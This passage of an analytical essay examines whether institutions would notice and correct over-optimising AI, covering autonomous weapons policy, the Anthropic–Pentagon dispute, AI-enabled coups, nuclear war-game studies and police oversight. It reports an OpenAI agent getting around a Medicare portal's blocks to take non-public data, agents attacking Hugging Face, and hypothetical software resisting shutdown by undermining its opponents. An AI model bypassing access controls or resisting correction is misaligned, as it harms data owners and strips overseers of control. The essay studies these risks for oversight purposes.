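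In a harsher version, being the only state to drop review is worth 12. Each state then does better by dropping review whatever its rival does, so trust alone cannot help, though verification still can. A state will keep review if it expects its rival to keep review unless the rival detects a violation, and if inspectors would catch more than about 29 per cent of violations.

But this kind of inspection is hard. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person approves a drone's strikes. That depends on the drone's software and the unit's procedures, both of which could change overnight. Inspectors would probably need records of who approved each strike, and armies guard those records closely.

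The model also assumes that states know how well their software works. Suppose a hidden flaw cuts the value of both states dropping review from 5 to 1. A state that knew this would keep review if it were 34 per cent confident that its rival would too, but a state that didn't know would need to be 71 per cent confident. Evidence that a system pursues the wrong goal can therefore slow a race, if leaders see it and believe it.

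### The Pentagon's rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as an official explained in remarks reported by Breaking Defense. Even a level 4 weapon can comply if officers use enough judgment in deciding where and when to launch it.

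The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also excludes cyber operations and any system that is not itself a weapon. Software that only proposes targets may therefore fall outside the directive, even if officers accept nearly all of them.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that a rushed revision could lead to American weapons killing American troops or foreign civilians. He added that an enemy might manipulate hastily built systems to cause such incidents, so that other countries would expel American forces. Rivalry is therefore also a reason for caution. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

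Hegseth had already made speed the priority in his AI strategy of January 2026, where he ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He described military AI as a race and told staff to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. A state in the game reasons the same way when it doubts that its rival will wait.

In September he applied similar reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon, and lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, so one who wants to avoid blame would find it easier to approve. This pressure to approve makes some sense here, because troops without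 these weapons may die, and the memo did not change the rules on when troops may fire them.

Some of the Pentagon's plans are far from complete. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, saying war was changing faster than the department's procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But the command is only a concept with a target date of October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

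KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a GAO audit, published in October, that drew on answers from officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Without monitoring, nobody will correct a system's objective if it is wrong. The division that helps teach staff about the principles had filled three of its 10 posts. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage.

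Congress may write stricter rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of how they select targets. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

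### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also refuse to let armed forces delegate certain decisions to AI. The Pentagon was already using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, when it asked in January 2026 for permission to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Governments normally apply this label to suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic but required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon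 and said it contained similar limits.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California. She called the supply chain risk designation illegal and baseless and found that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's evidence as "slim".

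On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies may still use it. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

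Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of essential military software cannot expect to decide which lawful operations it supports, because elected leaders and their commanders, not the company, are accountable for a war. Seventeen former national security officials took the other side in a court filing. They argued that companies will stop building safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for any it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

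The Pentagon's strong reaction to software that might refuse a task suggests it would not knowingly tolerate a system with aims of its own. But a system that appears to obey would not provoke that reaction. A supplier that knows its model's weaknesses is well placed to warn against giving it a weapon. The six-month period suggests that the Pentagon could not easily stop using Claude at once.

### Drones in Ukraine and target lists in Israel

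Drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate reported by The Straits Times. Most of the drones have a human pilot, but jamming often cuts the radio link before they reach their targets, so Ukrainian units use software that takes over for the last few hundred metres once the pilot has chosen a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The pilot still makes the decision, so this is level 2 at most, though the pilot may be unable to call the drone back if the link fails.

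A few drones may go further. Saker, a Ukrainian company, told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had carried out small-scale attacks without human involvement. A drone that searches an area and attacks whatever it recognises as an enemy vehicle is at level 4.

Ukraine also gives drone units points for hits they can prove on video, and the units exchange the points for equipment. The government can redirect hundreds of crews by changing how many points a target is worth. Points are a proxy for progress in the war, as body counts were for the Americans in Vietnam, although video makes hits harder to invent. People set the point values. If software set them, the scheme would be at level 5 even if a human pilot flew every drone.

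The best-known example of software that chooses targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In an investigation +972 Magazine published in April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers said that a system called Lavender had rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 people. A related system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to attack. Officers had to approve each person Lavender marked. Some described spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

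If the officers' account is right, Lavender was at level 2 on paper but had most of the real authority. Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. Even ten minutes each would have taken about 6,200 hours, which 20 analysts working ten-hour days could have finished in a month. According to the officers, the pressure came from superiors who kept demanding more targets; the enemy's speed did not force the army to review them so quickly.

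The US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in its war with Iran and says that people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. As with Lavender, the statement covers who formally decides but not how long anyone spent on each decision.

| System | Level | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning sensors | 1 | A national leader, after a warning |
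| Guided drones, Ukraine | 2 at most | The pilot, until the drone takes over |
| Lavender and the Gospel, Israel | 2 | An officer who approves each target |
| AI tools in the Iran war, United States | 1 or 2 | An officer, according to the military |
| Phalanx ship defence, United States | 3 | The software, unless the crew stops it |
| Drones that find their own targets, Ukraine | 4 | The software, in an area that people choose |

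### What the public and officers accept

Most people dislike autonomous weapons in the abstract. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries in the winter of 2020–21, 61 per cent of respondents opposed their use in war and 21 per cent supported it. A campaign against the weapons commissioned the survey, but the margin is wide.

Opposition to autonomous weapons weakens when people think about an enemy. In two survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more supportive of developing these weapons if other countries or armed groups might do so. They were also much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Voters may therefore respond to a rival as the states in the game do.

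Officers have mixed feelings too. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at two US war colleges in 2023 and found that they often distrusted weapons with AI but supported adopting them anyway. These officers were a small, select group judging hypothetical weapons, but their answers suggest that officers may use a system they distrust if they fear that an enemy will use one.

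### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been most willing to rule out handing decisions to AI where a mistake would do the most harm. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that people would keep control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should make that decision. The Senate committee's draft bill would make this American law.

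The game helps to explain why rivals could agree on this. A state with missiles hidden in submarines can still retaliate after an attack, so it loses less by taking time to think. If being the only side to keep review were worth 4 instead of 0, a state would need to be only 34 per cent confident that its rival would keep it too, compared with 71 per cent. Being the only side to drop review also offers little advantage, because a mistaken launch would be so terrible.

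These commitments cover only the decision to launch, and nobody can easily verify them. The bill would still let AI help to choose nuclear targets. AI could also interpret warnings of an attack. That use is level 1, but it could determine what a leader does with only minutes to respond. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An officer today could do the same only if she had a reason to doubt the system that came from outside it.

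### Language models in war games

Researchers have tested what language models would do if they made such decisions. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on important choices. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to what it did.

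Those models are now obsolete, but the results from newer ones are not reassuring. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive in games with a deadline. This is worrying because armed forces also have more reason to delegate decisions to AI when time is short.

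These games cannot predict how an army would behave. The researchers decided which actions were available and how to describe them, and the models may have treated the exercise as fiction. No general had to act on the advice. The studies are better evidence that a model's judgment can change with details its users might overlook, so an army would have to test the model under many conditions before trusting its advice.

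### Soldiers who can refuse

A leader might want an automated force because soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, because a leader who could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would need far fewer people to cooperate.

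The more people a coup depends on, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose a coup needs 20 units, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is only 12 per cent. If machines that always obey replace 17 of the units, the chance rises to 73 per cent. Real units watch one another, so one refusal may encourage others. Replacing the soldiers most likely to refuse first could therefore matter more than the total number replaced.

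Robots that close a parliament on a president's orders are not misaligned, and neither is the software that identified protest organisers for a minister. But misuse and misalignment can overlap. If an engineer secretly trained a state's robots to obey her, they would be misaligned from the state's point of view, though not from hers.

The remedies can also conflict. Designers could protect against a coup by training systems to refuse unlawful orders, but the systems would then have to judge which orders are lawful. If they judge badly, commanders may give an order and find that nothing carries it out, as in Christiano's scenario. An army might reduce this problem by limiting refusal to a few clear cases, such as orders to fire on a legislature, and by letting courts and legislators inspect the rules.

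Many people would have reason to stop a leader from building such a force. Officers would lose their careers and influence, legislators would lose their power over the government, and rival politicians could become its first victims. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar accepts that almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power, including many members of today's elite. She doubts this guarantees resistance, because the change could happen too fast, people might not recognise it in time, and a leader could buy off some potential objectors.

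Automation may also weaken people's bargaining power long before any coup. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research suggesting that many European governments extended the vote around major wars because they needed large numbers of citizens to fight. A government with robot soldiers would not have that reason to share power. But Britain had ended conscription by the early 1960s and the United States ended it in 1973, and neither took the vote away from citizens it no longer needed as soldiers.

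Taking control of a capital is also easier than governing a country. The LessWrong essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robots might follow orders that human soldiers would refuse. One reader replied that no number of robots could protect mines and factories from a hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. This objection is stronger while the economy depends on human workers, who can strike or commit sabotage, than if machines can also run the mines and build the next generation of robots.

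Opponents have the most influence before the force exists. The US Congress can refuse to pay for autonomous units, limit what they may do inside the country, or require several officials to approve any change to the list of people whose orders the units accept. Officers can insist on similar rules while the army still needs them to write its requirements and test its weapons.

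## Would existing institutions notice and correct an over-optimising system?

Legislators, courts and army officers can limit a system only if somebody notices it going wrong while they can still act. On the forums where Christiano published his story, critics gave several reasons to expect that people would usually catch an over-optimising system well before a catastrophe, though some of those reasons have held up better than others.

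### People drop tools that give bad answers

In 2019 one critic gave the example of George Dantzig's diet. Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US military, invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s. It is a fast way to choose quantities that make a total as large or as small as possible within certain limits. He later used it to plan his own meals and told his wife to serve whatever the computer chose. He wanted to feel full, so the program maximised the weight of the food minus its water. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and followed a common-sense diet.

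The critic thinks people generally try a new method on everything, soon find out where it fails, and keep it for the problems it solves. People mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve, although someone in 1950 might have feared that computers would make society neglect love, honour and justice because nobody can calculate them. If AI follows the same pattern, agencies will try optimising systems widely and drop the bad ones with little harm done.

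But Dantzig's program only gave advice, so he found the mistake before it harmed anyone. A system that sends out patrol cars or letters affects people before anyone has judged its plan, and its mistakes may be much harder to spot. Anyone can see that drinking 500 gallons of vinegar is absurd, but a patrol roster that avoids the streets where people sell drugs looks ordinary.

Dantzig also had to eat the results himself. Officials who run an agency's software may not suffer when it goes wrong, and they may like what it produces. Australian officials saw that Robodebt's averaging was faulty before the scheme began, yet the scheme took five years to stop. The history of computing is therefore good evidence about tools that harm their own users when they fail, but much weaker evidence about tools that agencies use on other people.

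### Institutions that are hard to push

In 2021 another critic asked why a police force would give AI systems enough power to deceive and coerce citizens if the force didn't want that. Legislators seemed unlikely to press for it, since voters rarely look closely at laws, and public opinion has little effect on the police, the armed forces or the civil service. The critic concluded that such institutions are almost immune to over-optimisation. Politicians don't seem to pursue even economic growth very hard, though it is easy to measure, since they ignore much of what economists recommend for raising it. The critic also expected AI to make societies rich enough to afford a great deal of waste, leaving little reason to hand power to a ruthless optimiser.

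Christiano replied that he expects measurable goals to become easier to pursue than other goals, so organisations that pursue them will gain resources at the expense of the rest. He was not predicting fiercer competition. His argument is more plausible for companies than for agencies, because a police force that reports less crime can't take over the next county the way a company that makes more money can buy its rivals.

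However, the critic conceded that the danger is greater where an organisation's success depends on politicians who look only at simple figures. Many agencies are in that position, as was the one that ran Robodebt. Leaders can press for a better figure even when voters aren't paying attention.

The same pressure can stop an agency from correcting a mistake it has noticed. Clarke describes a police chief who realises that minimising reported crime has had perverse effects. Changing course would probably raise the department's reported crime and damage the chief's career, so the chief carries on.

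If public opinion can't change the police, it can't push them towards a bad target, but it also can't make them give up a harmful patrol planner. Yet the critic also expected an exceptionally harmful technology to meet exceptionally strong opposition. Both expectations can be right if agencies resist mild pressure but yield to severe pressure, as British ministers did within days over the exam algorithm. But a police service that gets slightly worse every month may never provoke that much anger.

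The critic later partly withdrew this case, which had assumed that Christiano meant narrow programs with no general ability to reason. The critic had argued that such a program could hardly keep surveys from revealing police failures while people were trying to stop it. Christiano replied that he meant systems that understand the world well. Today's patrol software is therefore a poor test of his story, and its limitations are reassuring only for now.

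### Several watchdogs, one set of records

Agencies are rarely judged by a single number. A court asks whether a police stop was lawful, an auditor asks what it cost, a journalist asks who got hurt, and opposition politicians look for anything that embarrasses the government. A system that improves one figure by sacrificing everything else should therefore draw objections from at least one of them.

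How much protection several watchdogs provide depends on where they get their information. Suppose five watchdogs oversee a police force, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing within a year that its software is discouraging victims from reporting crime. If they work independently from separate evidence, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Now suppose all five rely on the force's records, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the records show no sign of the problem. The chance of detection falls to 0.4 × 83 per cent, or about 33 per cent, which is barely better than one watchdog with its own evidence. Adding more watchdogs that rely on the same records could not raise it above 40 per cent.

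In England and Wales, separate evidence exposed bad police records. Since the early 1980s, a government survey has asked households about crimes against them, including crimes they never reported. In January 2013, official statisticians pointed out that police-recorded crime had been falling faster than crime measured by the survey. Police officers then told a parliamentary committee that colleagues were under pressure to leave crimes unrecorded. A year after the statisticians' warning, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark from the police figures, and inspectors later estimated that forces failed to record about one in five of the crimes reported to them.

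These institutions noticed and responded, but slowly. Regular outside audits of crime records had ended in 2007. The survey worked because police officers couldn't influence whom it interviewed, a protection that a more capable system might get around.

### What American officials know about their police

Oversight of American police is weaker. *Policing's Information Problem* finds that elected officials occasionally pass laws to restrain the police but almost never pass laws to check that policing works. The article presents this as a puzzle, because police stop tens of millions of people a year, many of them innocent, and everyone wants to be safe, so officials should have strong reasons to find out whether the police do their job well. A patrol planner that respected everyone's rights but sent cars to the wrong streets would probably break none of the laws that restrain the police.

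One reason is that mayors trust their own police. In a survey of more than 70 American mayors, respondents were disturbed by recent cases of excessive force but still felt their own officers were well trained to handle such situations. Another reason is fear of the police lobby. After a SWAT team, a heavily armed police unit, mistakenly raided a Maryland mayor's home and killed his dogs, he proposed a law requiring police to report how often they used such teams. The law passed despite strong police opposition, but the legislature later let it expire.

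Secrecy makes an over-optimising system harder to notice. When the American Civil Liberties Union asked police departments about their SWAT teams, more than half did not reply. Officials who rely on the police's own crime figures could also miss manipulation of those figures by officers or software.

Even accurate figures can mislead someone who has nothing to compare them with. New York's police began using number-plate readers in 2006. Reported car thefts fell by 42 per cent, from 17,855 in 2005 to 10,334 in 2010, and the force's former chief spokesman partly credited the readers. But car theft was falling nationwide, and studies in northern Virginia and Mesa, Arizona, found that such readers had no detectable effect on it. A mayor who saw only the city's figures might have credited the technology with the whole fall.

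Courts also seldom examine police work in detail, because most criminal cases end in guilty pleas and most lawsuits against cities end in settlements.

Officials do act when a failure is plain to see. Within weeks of George Floyd's killing in 2020, at least 16 state legislatures had introduced, amended or passed 159 bills and resolutions on policing. The article describes most of the reforms as minor and the effort as already losing momentum. Still, the response was far faster than any that followed decades of poor statistics. Bystanders had filmed Floyd's death, but a victim's decision not to report a crime produces no such footage.

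The article recommends more cost–benefit analysis, reviews after serious failures, and specialist bodies to oversee the police. The analysis would have to count the harm that policing does to people as well as the crime it prevents. That could make it harder for an agency to improve a single figure while harming the public, provided the analysts collected some of the evidence themselves.

### Training systems on people's judgement

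Engineers can train AI on people's judgements instead of crude figures. YouTube's recommendation system at first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from viewers' feedback. A police force could likewise ask residents and experienced officers to judge a system's plans.

The critic writing in 2021 expected this to become easier as AI improves. People can follow a vague instruction in an unfamiliar job after seeing a few examples, and a very capable system should be able to do the same. A system that understood courts, surveys and newspapers well enough to get around them should also understand what a police chief means by safer streets.

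Christiano answers that a system may understand what people want without pursuing it. Engineers don't understand how these systems work inside, so they have to select systems by trial and error, which requires quick results. Nobody can train a patrol planner on thousands of separate ten-year periods, so engineers have to hope that what it learns on short tasks will carry over to long ones.

An AI system's planning skill could carry over from short tasks to long ones even if its goal is wrong. For example, it might learn to build hour-long plans out of minute-long ones and day-long plans out of hour-long ones, then use the same method to plan for weeks and years. If its short tasks rewarded fewer crime reports, it might become good at suppressing reports over a decade.

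The critic doubted that a goal learned this way would carry over to longer tasks. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has little in common with reducing it over ten years, so the short task hardly determines what the system would do with the long one. Christiano considers this an open empirical question. He also thinks researchers will most likely find ways to train AI on goals that nobody can easily measure, and he wrote his story to describe what happens if they don't.

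Agencies also have the difficulty of deciding who should rate the system's plans. If the raters are station commanders who want low crime figures, the system will learn to produce plans they like. Residents might give better ratings, but they can't judge harms they never hear about. Careful ratings take time and money, while crime figures already exist. A force on a tight budget might train its software mostly on the figures even if it knew ratings would be better.

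### Is software easier to inspect than people?

Clarke's post started a dispute about whether replacing people with AI would make misconduct harder to find. Clarke argued that outsiders can usually work out what a human institution is doing, which is why people who tampered with figures for CompStat, the police management system, eventually got caught. Machine-learning systems are harder to understand, so the same tampering might go undetected.

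Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments. He considers these systems much easier to interpret than people, so an agency that replaced one employee with software would not become harder to inspect. A single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution, but Shah expects AI mainly to replace individual people while a catastrophe can still be prevented.

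Another commenter, Ofer, said it seems easier to learn why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post, because the editor can answer questions and other editors can comment on the choice. Ofer also worried that when AI systems deal with one another, such as an adviser to a chief executive and an adviser to the regulator, people might not even recognise how they were communicating. Shah thought this unlikely, since developers will probably train AI systems to communicate in ordinary language. Ofer doubted that such systems could compete with ones trained purely for business results.

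Clarke accepted that Christiano's story is closer to AI replacing individuals, but pointed out that an institution might not keep its old structure. People start in junior jobs and gain authority as they earn trust, but AI systems may not need to. Competition could favour a different arrangement that worked better, even if outsiders found it harder to follow. Shah agreed this was possible. He expects that organisations will still divide their work into separate parts that people can examine, but admitted that this argument is not particularly strong.

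Whether an agency would notice and correct an over-optimising system depends partly on the kind of inspection. An auditor with access to patrol-planning software can run it on the same night's data a thousand times, changing one fact each time, to see what affects the roster. She can't do that with a sergeant, and if she asks him for his reasons, he may not tell the truth. *Policing's Information Problem* cites a New York Times investigation which found that police officers had been lying in court for decades. But a sergeant who objects to an order can warn a journalist, while software may give no warning unless someone tests it.

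Such tests show how software responds to the cases an auditor thinks of trying, but not its effects on people, such as victims who stop reporting crime. Understanding a system also doesn't help if nobody acts on the findings, as happened with the early warnings about Robodebt.

### Should signs have appeared by 2019?

The critic who told the story of Dantzig's diet also pointed to a lack of evidence. Machine learning was already widely used by 2019, so if over-optimisation builds up gradually, some early signs should have been visible.

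Defenders of Christiano's story replied that it described a world in which AI did most of the work, whereas AI still played only a minor part in the economy. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the story hard to test, because almost any number of years without trouble would be compatible with it. Defenders also saw unfair algorithms as an early sign, since fairness is hard to measure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a more dramatic example, arguing that social media systems trained to maximise clicks were changing people's opinions to make their behaviour more predictable. That claim is contested, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said the company had changed its system.

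The critic's point was fair at the time. Since then, language models in experiments have exploited loopholes without anyone asking them to, and in 2026 AI agents began to do unwanted things outside the laboratory.

### The breach of an Australian health website

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already failed to obtain unpublished data from another Australian health body, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). At the Medicare portal, it found a way to make the server run its commands without a password and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models.

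The Medicare portal had refused some of the OpenAI agent's requests. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says that the agent "found a way around those blocks". OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend. This resembles over-optimisation on a small scale, because the agent pursued an answer in a way that the people who set the task presumably didn't want. But the agent did not work for the Australian government and had no authority over anyone. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

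The breach is therefore most useful as a test of how quickly institutions notice a problem. Information Age's timeline, drawing on documents released in parliament, shows how long each step took.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
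| 11 September | The agency's security staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government told the public | 97 |
| 10 November | The government accepted a review's recommendations | 144 |

OpenAI, not Services Australia, discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past runs. It began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. This partly supports Shah's view, because the company could search detailed records of what its systems had done. But those records belonged to OpenAI, and the company searched them only because of a separate, widely reported incident.

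OpenAI then took about four weeks to tell the agency, and it wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. It had no clear duty to tell the government. In October, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told parliament that they could currently choose whether to report such breaches and would welcome a law requiring them to, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

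Ministers acted fairly fast once they knew about the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese promising to investigate why government systems had missed it and why OpenAI had taken so long to report it. Less than seven weeks after the announcement, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans an AI regulator that could test models itself and impose penalties. The government also released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request, and these showed delays on both sides.

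The review was not fully independent, however. Services Australia helped carry it out, and the government published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether the review explained why the agency missed the breach. Albanese presented mandatory reporting as settled, although the review recommended only that the government "consider" it. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027.

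According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, police had not opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering a new offence for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their AI. Without that offence, a company might escape punishment for a similar breach because nobody there intended it.

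Over-optimisation inside an agency would probably be harder to catch than what the Medicare agent did. That agent left records and created a small test file on the server, and nobody in the government wanted what it had done. A patrol planner could suppress crime reports without breaking into anything, and its managers would be pleased with the lower crime figures.

### Did governments use less AI afterwards?

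No clear example has emerged of a government cutting back its own use of AI in response to the incidents of 2026. Marles instead responded by telling Australians that they could not run away from the technology and should work with the leading AI companies to shape it. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that the US government can't enforce in court.

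Sweden came closest to cutting back its government's use of AI. On 26 October its Government Offices, which support the prime minister and ministries, blocked the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude on staff work computers. Gulf News' *Sweden bans direct access to ChatGPT and Claude on government work computers* attributes this to fears that staff would enter confidential information into services without proper data agreements. Staff can still use Microsoft's Copilot, and some can still use the two blocked models through a government-controlled platform. The tax agency and the agency that runs compulsory care homes have imposed similar restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude, citing security risks*.

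The Swedish restrictions offer some support for the critics, although they were unrelated to rogue agents. They followed an internal audit at the country's transport agency, which found problems with how staff handled sensitive information and AI-generated answers. Other parts of the government acted on the audit without waiting for a public scandal.

The US government's main restriction also concerned data. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, because they might send sensitive information to China, according to Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026). The order favours other suppliers but does not limit how much authority agencies may give to software.

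Governments can also act quickly against a model they consider dangerous. In June the Trump administration had Anthropic disable access to its latest models on national security grounds, according to Aldane's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. But ordering a company to withdraw a product is different from giving up software that an agency depends on.

The US Senate limits delegation by letting staff use three approved chatbots but not agents that can reach internal files and email on their own, according to *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026). The Senate approved the chatbots in March, before the summer's incidents, so the policy wasn't a reaction to them. Because the policy restricts what software can reach, the Senate can keep a misaligned agent out of its files without first detecting that it is misaligned.

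## Could a state take the power back?

A government that finds its police software is harming the public can switch it off only if the police can manage without it. After years of delegating work to the software, the police may not be able to, or the people in charge may not want to try. The result would be lock-in, a situation that nobody can reverse without sacrifices people would refuse to make.

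### Five routes to lock-in

Christiano said little in his original story about why people couldn't change course. Clarke suggested five reasons, all of which could apply to a police force.

Short-term incentives discourage police forces from giving up predictive software. A force with a crime target and a tight budget gets closer to its target by running cheap software than by paying staff to check whether the software treats people fairly. If one chief gives up the software while others keep it, that chief's force falls behind.

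People who benefit from a system will also resist rules against it. Economists call this regulatory capture. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators were considering new rules. A police software company could fund the politicians who oversee its contract, and commanders who were promoted because of the crime statistics might support it.

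It may also be unclear whether anything is wrong. The software is improving the figures, so they look good, while critics may have little more than a sense that the city has got worse. Clarke describes a year in which New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent, although officers told interviewers that the true fall was about 40 per cent. Even that is a large improvement, so a mayor could honestly defend the system that produced it.

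Dependency is the fourth route. Clarke compares dependence on AI to dependence on electricity. If research showed that using electricity would make the distant future worse, people would look for ways to modify the grid and try to discredit the research, but would be unlikely to give electricity up. Skills would disappear too, because a society that relied on AI doctors and lawyers would close most of its medical and law schools. Similarly, a police force might have no sergeants left who had planned a night's patrols.

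Finally, the systems themselves may resist being switched off. If software raises residents' reported sense of security, switching it off would lower that measure, so software that planned far enough ahead would have a reason to prevent the shutdown. Software that only plans patrols could do little except hide the problem, but a more general system could divide its opponents, cut funding for research on alternatives or undermine the people leading the campaign against it.

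In a comment on Clarke's post, Rohin Shah said that dependency on AI systems and opposition from them covered his main reasons for expecting lock-in. The record of automated benefits partly supports him. Incentives, self-interest and disputed figures kept Robodebt going for years. The government could still end it with an announcement, because the software did nothing to prevent that and staff had checked earnings by hand only a few years before.

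### The comparison with New Zealand

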